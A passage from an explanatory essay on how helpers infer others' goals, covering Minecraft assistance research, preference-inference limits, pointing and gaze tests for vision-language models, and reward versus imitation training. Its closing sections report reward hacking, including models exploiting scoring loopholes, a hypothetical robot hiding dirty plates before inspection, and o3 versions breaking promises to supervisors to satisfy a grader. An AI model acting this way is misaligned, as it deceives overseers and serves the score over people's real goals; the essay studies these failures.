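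The person's move is correct for either shape, but it still tells the robot something. Someone who wants the low shape has to play at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape could equally well have started with the top. Say that the robot's prior probability for the low shape is 0.4. By Bayes' rule,

P(low | side) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

If the robot ignored the evidence from the block, it would still guess the tall shape and place the last block on top. Given that evidence, it should place the block at the side, which earns about 0.14 points on average, while placing it on top would lose about as much.

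With a prior of 0.2, the same calculation gives only 0.33, and the robot puts its block on top. A person who wants the low shape can't prevent this, because their only other move is to put a block on top themselves, which spoils the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, at least in the short term. Making the robot assume that people act more rationally doesn't help, since playing at the side is perfectly rational for both goals.

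Their solution is a robot that models people as choosing their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants the tall shape should play on top, because that move makes the goal clear. So if they play at the side, they must want the low shape, and the robot can build it whatever its prior was. This depends on the person reasoning in the same way, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only in calculations. They argue that the robot would be easier to steer even if its model of the person were somewhat wrong.

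### Three ways to train the assistant

Nobody could do these sums for the Minecraft game by listing every goal, because its grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or filled with one of nine materials, which allows for more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. But the houses people build have floors, walls and roofs, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses that people had built in an earlier study, and tested assistants on houses not used in training. An assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the house, but it needs to know a lot to add the last decorations.

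Training takes millions of steps, so the assistants practised with simulated players. The researchers based these on recordings of five people building 18 houses. An experienced Minecraft player helped with half of the houses and, like the assistants, did not see the blueprint.

#### Reward

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method of training by reward. The basic method has no component that predicts which house the player wants to build.

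On average, this assistant built none of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depended partly on what the player did and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned to place very few.

Laidlaw and colleagues raised the assistant's share of the house to 7% by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal that showed it which material belonged where it had just placed a block. That signal reveals part of the goal, so the 7% does not come from reward alone. They also warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

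#### Imitation

The second method copied people's actions, in two stages modelled on how companies train language models. In pretraining, a network learned to predict a simulated player's next action from 10,000 recorded games with the blueprints removed. The resulting assistant mostly acts when it is confident about what the player will do next, like software that completes a programmer's line of code. In fine-tuning, the network learned to copy the experienced player who had helped people build. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best version. The pretrained assistant built about 2% of the house, and the fine-tuned one about 3%.

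#### Predicting the house and planning

AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method, adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go better than any human. AlphaZero plans by simulating sequences of moves, which requires it to know the rules and who has won. An assistant doesn't know which blocks will earn points or what the player will do, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For every cell in the grid, the network estimates the probability of each material. The search then scores each simulated move by its average reward over the houses that the network considers possible:

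expected reward = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × P(θ | what has happened so far)

Suppose a cell should either contain stone or be empty, and the network gives stone a probability of p. Placing stone there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5. Even then, the assistant may do better to work on something more certain while the player reveals more of the house.

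AssistanceZero built 26% to 27% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant trained by PPO and one trained by imitation in separate tests, each with a different simulated player. The player in the PPO test learned only by imitation, while the player in the other test also planned ahead and finished more of the house on its own.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Built by assistant |
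|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
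| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

We therefore can't conclude from these figures that PPO's 7% beats imitation's 3%. But AssistanceZero did far better than its rivals in both tests.

### Building with real players

Sixteen people then each built a house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They weren't told how their assistants differed. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small, but the difference between the two AI assistants' ratings is large compared with the uncertainty in them (about 0.4 and 0.3 either way). The study did not include PPO.

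Players particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. A habit of breaking blocks like the one the player has just broken could produce the same behaviour without any inference about the player's goal. We would need a control condition to distinguish the two explanations in a toddler. Researchers studying AssistanceZero can also compare the house its network predicts before and after the correction, although its moves might still come from something simpler than that prediction.

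The assistant has adopted the player's goal, in the sense that its training rewards it for bringing about the house the player wants. It is harder to argue that the two have a joint goal. The simulated player in training plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it does not rely on the assistant. A real player may come to rely on it, for example by leaving it to finish a roof while they work elsewhere, but the study did not test what either would do if the other stopped. The assistant also never has to deal with a player who changes their mind, because θ stays fixed throughout a game. That case distinguished a concerned infant from one who only wants to complete a goal.

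### Is the comparison fair?

AssistanceZero both infers goals and learns from reward, so its success does not show that inferring goals is an alternative to learning from reward. During training, the program also corrected the network's predictions against the real blueprint. An assistant in ordinary life, such as one helping a man hang up washing, would have no equivalent record of what the person wants.

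Seeing the blueprints can't be the whole explanation, though. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained several PPO assistants to predict the house, and none built more than about 3% of it. The best PPO assistant didn't have this extra training. Knowing the likely goal seems to help little unless the assistant also learns how to act on it, which AssistanceZero does through its search. Once trained, it built just as much with the search switched off. The part of the network that chooses moves shares most of its layers with the part that predicts the house, so the move-choosing part may still have been using the same information.

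Going by the listed settings, AssistanceZero also trained on more steps than the PPO assistant (about 8 million versus about 5 million), and it ran 100 simulations before each move. More training might have helped PPO, but an assistant that has learned to place hardly any blocks gets little information from further training.

#### Too few examples to copy

The comparison is less fair to imitation. Only nine recorded games showed an expert helping someone, and it was the same expert each time. The 10,000 pretraining games showed a simulated player building alone, so they contained no examples of helping. An assistant that predicts the player's next move and makes it may also get in the way, whereas a good helper would complement the player's work. Training on thousands of recordings of skilled helpers might produce a much better imitator.

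Copying also lets errors build up. If a copy makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, its chance of getting through 200 moves without one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Each mistake can lead to a situation that isn't in the recordings, where the copy is more likely to make another. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that this happened to their simulated players. The best imitator predicted what real people would do next better than any of the other seven simulated players, but after 20 minutes it had finished only 71% of the house, while real people had finished 95%. Adding planning raised this to 91% and made its predictions only slightly worse. The fine-tuned assistant probably had the same problem, although a shortage of examples could also explain its poor results.

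#### The method they did not test

Companies usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF. They say that raters would have had to compare single moves, that more than half of these only take the assistant from one place to another, and that it is hard to judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that fine-tuned language models often perform nearly as well as those trained with RLHF.

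The first is a good reason not to use the standard procedure. The second is less convincing, because the fine-tuned assistant was almost useless and had plenty of room to improve. Raters could perhaps have compared whole games, or a minute of play at a time. The study therefore supports the claim that AssistanceZero beats imitation from a few examples, but not that it beats the full method behind today's chatbots.

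### What watching can't settle

Even an assistant that had watched someone forever might not know what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what they want and p is the planner that turns their wants into behaviour, including all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

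For any behaviour and any R, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore R and always produce that behaviour. The man's reach for the clothespin could therefore have several explanations:

- he wants it and is good at getting what he wants;
- he wants to avoid it and is exactly as bad at getting what he wants;
- he wants nothing, and his arm just does that.

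More observation won't help, because all three predict the same reach in every situation. This is worse than the problem in the block game, where the person's next move would often have settled the matter.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). The explanation on which the man wants nothing is simpler still, because it needs only a description of what he does, while a sensible account has to describe both his wants and the particular ways he falls short of them. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what that is, but it is hard to see why a language suited to the task would need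 much code for a minus sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must start with assumptions about how people err, because behaviour alone can't supply them. Baker and colleagues' model, for example, assumes approximate rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. An infant who helps the man presumably relies on some of them too.

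So inferring goals may still be possible despite the proof. A designer can also use cases where the goal is known to learn how people err, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. AssistanceZero does something similar when it learns from games with known blueprints. But outside a game, someone has to say what the goals in the examples were, and relying on people's own reports assumes that they know what they want.

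#### When the assumptions are wrong

An assistant that is wrong about which options a person had may misread their choices. Suppose a man buys peanuts because the shop has sold out of the crisps he prefers. A robot that assumes the crisps were available will conclude that he prefers peanuts. In the worst case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes, the person's choice is the worst one for their real goal among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot becomes more confident that they have the opposite goal.

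Short-sightedness causes similar trouble. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who looks only a few steps ahead and so heads for a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further off. A robot that assumes the person is roughly rational infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more. In these simulations, ignoring the kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself, because a robot that knew a person was short-sighted could allow for it.

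People also improve with practice, so someone new to Minecraft may get better at placing blocks while still wanting to build the same house. *Human irrationality* and most other work on inferring goals treat a person's way of acting as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what a person wants while they are still learning.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that small errors of exactly the wrong kind in an assistant's model of a person can cause arbitrarily large errors about the person's goals. But under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error about the goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This is encouraging because it means better models of people should produce better assistants.

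Results from the Minecraft game are similar. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight simulated players. Two of these players had learned only from reward and built about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with the full range of players. An assistant used to highly skilled partners may take a block placed by mistake as a sign of what the player wants. If a designer has to guess how rational people are, it seems safer to guess slightly low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in simple grid worlds, particularly when there was little data.

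### From Minecraft to language models and robots

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train language models in the same way, by treating each message in a conversation as a move and the user's task as the hidden goal. Others have since adapted parts of the idea, mostly without AssistanceZero's search.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop the assumption that the person's goal is fixed. Their assistant keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language, and adds, removes and ranks them as the conversation continues. For example, someone may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later mention that it can't contain dairy. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, assistants that kept such a list matched users' wishes better than those without one. The users were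 also language models, so this is weaker evidence than the Minecraft ratings.

An assistant that can talk also has to decide when to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the assistant estimates how much better its next action would be if it knew the answer, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. In a simulated household task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, acting first often worked better, much as the Minecraft assistant builds a wall and waits to see whether the player breaks it. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains a language model to predict the user's reply to a draft answer, much like AssistanceZero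 predicts the player's next move, and to revise the draft before sending it.

These users all first say something about what they want. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) reserves its highest level of initiative for robots that help without being given a goal or knowing how the person will act. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) aims for this kind of help. Its robot doesn't wait for a request but acts when it sees a person change something in the workspace.

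#### Learning to infer goals without a blueprint

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on help without requests, because it removes AssistanceZero's main advantage, the known goals. Its language model observes a person's actions and proposes several possible goals, each with a probability. The model receives more reward if those goals would make the person's actions likely, and it is never given the correct goal. A separate planner then uses the proposed goals to choose how to help, for instance by fetching plates for someone setting a table.

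In a simulated household, a small model trained this way helped a simulated person finish 19% faster, compared with 2% before training. The speedup was 9% with GPT-5.2 and 18% with Gemini 3 Flash, two much larger commercial models that have since been superseded. When twelve real people controlled the main character, the small model saved about 20% and Gemini 3 Flash about 23%, but the difference was not significant. In a simpler world of coloured blocks, neither commercial model helped, because their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

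The model helped more when it proposed several possible goals. The household gain fell from 19% to 10% when it could propose only one, and to 5% when training no longer rewarded it for spreading its probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also had to discourage implausible goals, because the model could otherwise earn reward by proposing that the person wanted every object in the house, which would make almost anything they did look sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore still applies, since the method's assumptions about people come from the planner or language model that estimates which actions and goals are likely.

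#### Helping without inferring a goal

Some kinds of help may not require working out a person's goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to increase what the programmer can do next, without trying to infer what they want. It completes code while the continuation is predictable and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

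This is good evidence against the view that a useful assistant must infer its user's particular goal. The method resembles that of the pretrained Minecraft assistant, which also acted mainly when it could predict the player's next move. That assistant built only 2% of the house. The method probably works better for code, because much of a program is routine and there are vast numbers of examples to learn from. A helper like this could pass the man his next clothespin if people in his position nearly always wanted one. It would have more difficulty when he wanted something unusual, because it stops acting when his choices become hard to predict.

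## AI models tested on pointing, gaze and infants' expectations

The Minecraft assistant received the player's every move as exact data. An assistant helping a man hang up washing would first have to see what he was doing, including where he pointed and looked. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, are the obvious candidates. They learn largely from text and images that people have made, so they might have learned to interpret pointing and gaze.

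### Following a finger

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, tested whether AI models can tell what a person is pointing at, using a set of questions called EgoPoint-Bench. In each trial, the model gets a picture from the viewpoint of a person pointing, with their hand visible, and a question such as "How do I use this?" The answer depends on which object the person means. The questions are multiple-choice, true-or-false or open-ended. Eight volunteers wearing smart glasses took 1,162 of the pictures in places such as shops, streets and zoos. The rest show computer-generated rooms, in which a program draws a straight line from the fingertip to the object and discards the picture if anything is in the way.

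Gemini 3 Pro averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 Instant 59%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the models that anyone can download, 61%. Three people averaged 96% on a sample of the questions, and guessing would give about 30%. The correction for guessing used earlier for dogs works here too. If the chance of guessing right is g instead of one half, a model whose share of correct answers is c follows the finger on a fraction f of trials, where

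f = (c − g)/(1 − g) = (0.62 − 0.30)/0.70 ≈ 0.46

This figure is rough because the 30% applies only to questions with set answers, and a model can sometimes answer from the scene without using the pointing finger. It also can't be used to rank models against dogs, because the dogs choose between two cups on a bare floor, while a model may be shown a crowded shop.

Li and colleagues sorted 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B by type. Most often, the model chose something next to the finger, or ignored the hand and chose whatever stood out. In one photograph, a person points at a white jacket, but the fingertip appears closer to a brown one, and both models get it wrong. A dog that had learned to search near hands would make the same mistake. Many tests with dogs could not reveal this habit, because the correct cup is also the one nearest the hand.

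The models make mistakes even when the question makes clear that it is about a gesture. On the computer-generated pictures, Gemini 3 Pro did worse when the question included the words "the object I am pointing at" (51%) than when it used only "this" (60%), although the two wordings went with different pictures.

#### Does training on pointing help?

The researchers then trained eight downloadable models a little further on computer-generated pictures of pointing. The models' average scores rose by 15 to 25 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that models do badly partly because their usual training data contain few examples of pointing from this viewpoint.

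That is plausible, but the averages make the improvement look larger than it was. On real photographs, the gains were only 5 to 14 points, and much of that came from trick questions, such as ones about something that isn't there. InternVL3.5-8B improved from 51% to 90% on these trick questions but stayed at about 50% on basic ones, such as what the object was or what colour it was. Qwen3-VL-8B improved on the basic questions from 48% to 60%, so some models probably learned something about pointing as well as about trick questions.

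*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 300 short videos instead of still pictures. GPT-5 answered 63% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B 68%, compared with 26% for guessing. GPT-5 did better when it only had to name the object (76%) than when it had to keep track of several points in order (54%).

To find out what limited the models, the researchers fine-tuned InternVL3-8B on examples of pointing, but its score for naming the object rose only slightly, from 66.1% to 68.5%. When they also gave it the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand, it reached 75%, which suggests that it had trouble working out the hand's position from the video. When they instead drew an arrow from the fingertip on the video, it reached only 70.2%, so it may also have had trouble following a line to its end.

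In a third test, reported in *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) told downloadable models where the hand was in the picture. Given the gesture and a partial description such as "that boy", Qwen3-VL-8B located the right object in real photographs about 70% of the time, compared with 92% for people. When asked questions about the object, the model was right 52% of the time and people 88%. Telling the model where the hand is therefore doesn't close the gap, though the hand's location doesn't show which way the finger points.

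#### Newer models

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published pointing scores for newer ones, so the results may well be out of date. *PointerBench* (2026) tests how precisely models can locate details on a computer screen. GPT-5 scored 23, GPT-5.6 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5 83. A screen is flat and has no hands in it, so these scores don't show that the newer models can follow a pointing finger, but they do suggest that the models see fine detail much better. Low scores on such tests can also come from formatting problems. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 3, perhaps because *PointerBench* did not convert the model's coordinates into the expected format.

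### Heads and eyes

A person's gaze is a subtler signal than a pointing finger, and dogs did poorly when gaze was their only cue. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,360 photographs of a man at a table, looking at one of two to four objects. The models had to pick that object from a list. In an earlier round with 900 similar photographs, 94 of 111 models did not do significantly better than chance. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 was right in the main study when the man turned his head naturally. The figures for people come from the earlier photographs, which were about equally hard.

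| Objects on the table | People | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 94% | 64% | 50% |
| Three | 88% | 46% | 33% |
| Four | 76% | 31% | 25% |

In other photographs, the man kept his head still and moved only his eyes from object to object. With three or four objects on the table, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B more often chose the object his head was facing than the one he was looking at. Their answers showed no sign of depending on his eyes. GPT-4o's answers depended partly on his eyes but mainly on his head.

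The direction of the head is usually a good guide to where someone is looking, and often the only one when the eyes are hard to see. But an assistant that relied on it would miss a sidelong glance at a clothespin. People did well with pictures of the same size, and larger pictures did not help GPT-5.2, so small pictures are not the main problem. Explaining how to do the task also made little or no difference. The models did worse than people even when the man's head and eyes pointed the same way, so they are not especially good at judging head direction.

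Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the training data contain few clear pictures of eyes, especially eyes looking in a different direction from the head. To test this, they fine-tuned GazeLLE, a specialised program for locating what people are looking at, on their own photographs. When the head and eyes disagreed, its accuracy rose from 16%, which is below chance, to 34%, which is above it. This gives their explanation some support, but GazeLLE is not a vision-language model, and the test photographs showed the same few people as the training photographs.

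Fine-tuning had a much larger effect in Wang, Cui and colleagues' *VL4Gaze* (2025), which used ordinary photographs. Models had to identify which of eight directions a person was looking in. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 58% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 49% and GPT-5 44%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 33% to 86%.

This is good evidence that a lack of suitable training data limits the models, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught Qwen3-VL-8B to read eyes. The fine-tuning photographs came from a collection on which GazeLLE had already performed as well as people, yet GazeLLE still followed the man's head in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A model can probably do well on ordinary photographs by learning to judge head direction more accurately.

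### What infants expect of a moving shape

A point or a glance shows which object a person has in mind, but not what they want with it. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) comes closer to testing whether an observer can infer what someone wants. It uses silent cartoons in which a simple shape moves around a grid. In one task, the shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects swap places. An observer who thinks the shape wants that object should be surprised if the shape now goes to the other one, even though it is going to the same place as before.

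In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues showed the cartoons to 11-month-olds over Zoom and to three neural networks. They treated longer looking by the infants and larger prediction errors by the networks as signs of surprise. Two of the networks predicted the shape's next movement and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three had trained on thousands of simpler cartoons of the same kind.

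The infants looked longer when the shape went to a new object (p = 0.049). The networks instead predicted that the shape would return to the same place, whatever was there. Infants also looked longer when a shape that had always taken direct routes made a needless detour (p = 0.008), and the networks' predictions matched this result. But after a shape had taken detours for no reason, the networks predicted that it would keep doing so. The infants did not seem to expect this, though their result was not significant.

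The infants' results are less impressive than the Neuroscience News headline *Infants Outperform AI in "Commonsense Psychology"* suggests. Only two of the six tasks produced a significant difference, and one of those was barely significant. For example, infants as a group showed no surprise when the shape went to fetch a key it no longer needed. Stojnic and colleagues point out that the infants had never handled such a key, which may be why. The "AI" in the headline was three networks trained on cartoons, none of them a vision-language model.

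#### Programs that pass the test

A program can do very well on this benchmark if its designers build in the idea of a goal. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used a version of Baker and colleagues' method for inferring goals. Their program assumes that each shape has preferences among objects and tends to take short routes to them, and it learns from the cartoons what a particular shape prefers and how direct its routes are. Suppose it starts out treating every strength of preference between a blue and a red object as equally likely. After the shape has gone to the blue one eight times, the probability that it will do so again is

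(8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9

and going to the red one would be surprising wherever the two objects were. The program picked the more plausible of two endings 99.7% of the time in tests of preference. Networks of the three kinds that Stojnic and colleagues used managed 26% to 48%, when guessing would give 50%.

But the program received the position of everything on the grid directly, so it didn't have to see anything. It also started with rules for how shapes can move. *AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark, likewise found that a program built on the assumption that agents plan their actions handled unfamiliar situations better than one that learned from examples. That program, too, needed an accurate layout of the scene and a built-in model of physics.

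Later networks have done better. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) describes one that set new records on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks and could keep track of which shape preferred which object. The earlier networks therefore probably failed more because of how they were built than because they learned from examples. The 2024 result seems to be the most recent on the benchmark, and nobody appears to have published one for a vision-language model.

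### Can't they see, or don't they understand?

When someone points at a jacket and a model names the wrong one, the model may not understand that the person is trying to show it something, or it may understand this but misjudge the angle of the finger. Visual error is at least part of the problem, because models also fail at visual tasks that don't involve people's aims. *BabyVision* (2026) tests basic visual skills such as tracking and telling similar things apart. GPT-5.2 scored 34% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Most models scored zero on a task that involved tracing lines through crossings.

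A model that can't trace a drawn line will struggle to follow an imaginary one from a fingertip. Gemini traced drawn lines correctly 83% of the time, yet Gemini 3 Pro was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on the pointing test EgoPoint-Bench. Following a pointing finger may be harder than tracing because the imaginary line runs through three dimensions.

Models that are bad at understanding pointing can still be good at guessing people's goals. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 63% on EgoPoint-Bench, but in the household simulation described earlier, a helper using the model's guesses about people's goals saved them time.

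Some evidence suggests that models have trouble inferring people's aims. *EgoProx* (2026) reports that GPT-5 could not reliably use signs of a person's intentions in first-person videos to predict what they would do next. A small model fine-tuned on examples about intentions did better in the cases shown. But GPT-5 also often misjudged where things were in relation to the person, which alone could explain the wrong predictions.

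Doing well on a pointing test wouldn't show that a model understands aims either. In EgoPoint-Bench's computer-generated pictures, a program chooses an object and turns the hand so that the finger points at it. A model could therefore learn to name the objects correctly by extending a line from the fingertip, without understanding that a person wanted to show it something.

None of these tests measures a wish to help. The pointing and gaze tests all include a question in words, and the model answers because its developers trained it to answer questions. In the cartoon tests, the model only has to make a prediction. To compare a model with the toddlers, researchers would have to let it operate a robot, give it no instructions, and have a man drop a clothespin and reach for it. They would also need the control condition, in which he throws the clothespin down on purpose.

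## What the cases imply for training AI by reward alone or imitation alone

Suppose engineers wanted a robot that would fetch the clothespins a man drops and leave the ones he throws away. They could train it by reward alone or by imitation alone, and the research on infants and animals suggests an argument against relying on either:

1. A helper acts on a goal that it has inferred, and not just on the movements it sees.
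2. Any finite set of rewards fits many goals, and so does any finite set of recorded actions.
3. Reward-only training favours whatever scores well, and imitation-only training favours whatever matches the recordings. Neither favours the intended goal over others that fit equally well.
4. Training by reward alone or by imitation alone therefore need not produce an agent that pursues the intended goal.

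The first premise has good support for eighteen-month-olds, who opened the cabinet more often when the man wanted to put his magazines inside. It is doubtful for dogs that follow a pointing finger, since they may only have learned where food turns up. The argument therefore applies only to helpers like the toddlers.

The second premise follows mostly from counting. Suppose training leaves out ten kinds of situation, and in each the robot can either fetch or stay where it is. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of behaving earn the same training score, and at most one of them matches what the man would want in all ten.

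The third premise is the easiest to attack. When several solutions fit equally well, learning methods tend to find the ones that are easier to learn. The argument would matter little in practice if the intended goal were usually the easiest to learn, but sometimes it isn't. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

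The conclusion is that training by reward alone or imitation alone need not produce a helper. Showing that it never could would require much stronger premises.

### Three robots and two clothespins

The first robot learns by reward. In training, the man drops a clothespin 90 times and throws one away 10 times. The robot gains a point for returning a dropped clothespin and loses one for returning a thrown one. It scores 80 if it returns them all and 90 if it returns only the dropped ones, so with enough practice it should learn the difference. But it may learn any rule that earns the same score. If thrown clothespins always landed more than two metres away and dropped ones never did, returning whatever landed within two metres would also score 90. A robot that learned this rule would ignore a dropped clothespin that rolled more than two metres down a slope, and return one that the man had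 thrown into the flower bed at his feet.

The scoring may also have a loophole. If the robot earns a point whenever a clothespin goes from the ground to the man's hand, it can earn extra points by knocking clothespins off the line and returning them.

The second robot copies recordings of a good human helper. It fetches after drops and stays put after throws, at least in gardens like the recorded ones. If the helper was daydreaming during one drop in ten, a perfect copy will also ignore one drop in ten. If the man never threw anything away in the recordings, the robot has no example to follow when he does, and will probably treat the throw as a drop.

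The third robot infers goals. With the invented figures used earlier, the probability p that the man wants the clothespin is 0.89 after he reaches for it and 0.125 after he throws it. If returning a wanted clothespin scores 1 and returning an unwanted one scores −1, the average score for returning it is 2p − 1, which is 0.78 after the reach and −0.75 after the throw. The robot therefore returns the clothespin he reaches for and leaves the one he throws, wherever they land. It will still go wrong if its assumptions about people are wrong, for example if this man throws clothespins towards his helper to have them put away. Somebody also has to give it those assumptions and make it act for the man, either by programming or by more training.

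All three robots could pass Warneken and Tomasello's test if they had practised on it. The infants had not practised, which is partly why their success is evidence about goals. We would have to change something that stayed constant in training to tell the robots apart.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. They argue that social intelligence follows from this because other agents are part of an agent's environment, and an agent that can anticipate and influence them will usually get more reward. So if the environment contains people or animals, learning to maximise reward should produce an understanding of them. Some support for this comes from the simulated agents whose networks carried information about where their partners were heading.

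Silver and colleagues give the examples of a squirrel that bluffs about where it has hidden its nuts and a kitchen robot that encourages young children to make less mess. The squirrel uses its understanding of its rivals to mislead them. The robot's reward is cleanliness, which they suggest a person might measure by inspecting the kitchen occasionally. The robot could score well by hiding the dirty plates before an inspection or by frightening the children out of the kitchen, and a better understanding of people would help it do both.

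Silver and colleagues can therefore be right about social understanding without refuting the argument, which is about the goal an agent pursues. Their view even partly supports the argument's second premise. If many different rewards would lead to much the same abilities, as they believe, then we can infer little about an agent's goal from its abilities.

Glukhov (2022) rejects the hypothesis altogether in *Reward is not enough*, arguing that maximising reward does not explain social intelligence or imitation. A narrower objection is more useful here. A single reward number might be enough to make an agent intelligent but not to align it, as the title of Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022) suggests.

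People could also give the reward themselves. Silver and colleagues mention thumbs-up buttons and surveys, which might capture goals that people recognise but can't define. This should help a good deal, but it rewards the agent for getting a thumbs-up, and people sometimes give one to work they haven't checked.

### Pleasing the grader

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In one harmless case, described in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), OpenAI trained a model with a scoring system that happened to favour answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned from this reward to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models to imitate its answers, and several of them also became fixated on creatures.

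*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models trained by reward in four controlled environments learned to exploit small loopholes, and that ordinary performance monitoring could easily miss this.

It is even harder to tell whether a well-behaved model is doing what its developers want or what it expects the grader (the program that scores it) to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two look the same. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark's team separated the two motives by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a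 supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a long run of reward training. In an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend on average. When the documents described disagreements between other parties, such as users and company leaders, the model's responses changed much less during training, so it had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

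This is strong evidence that reward training can produce a model that serves the grader. The experiment kept the task the same and changed only what somebody wanted. Research on pointing lacks experiments of this kind. However, the evidence comes from a single training run that included no safety training, and the trend was clearer in some tests than in others.

#### Comparing reward with imitation

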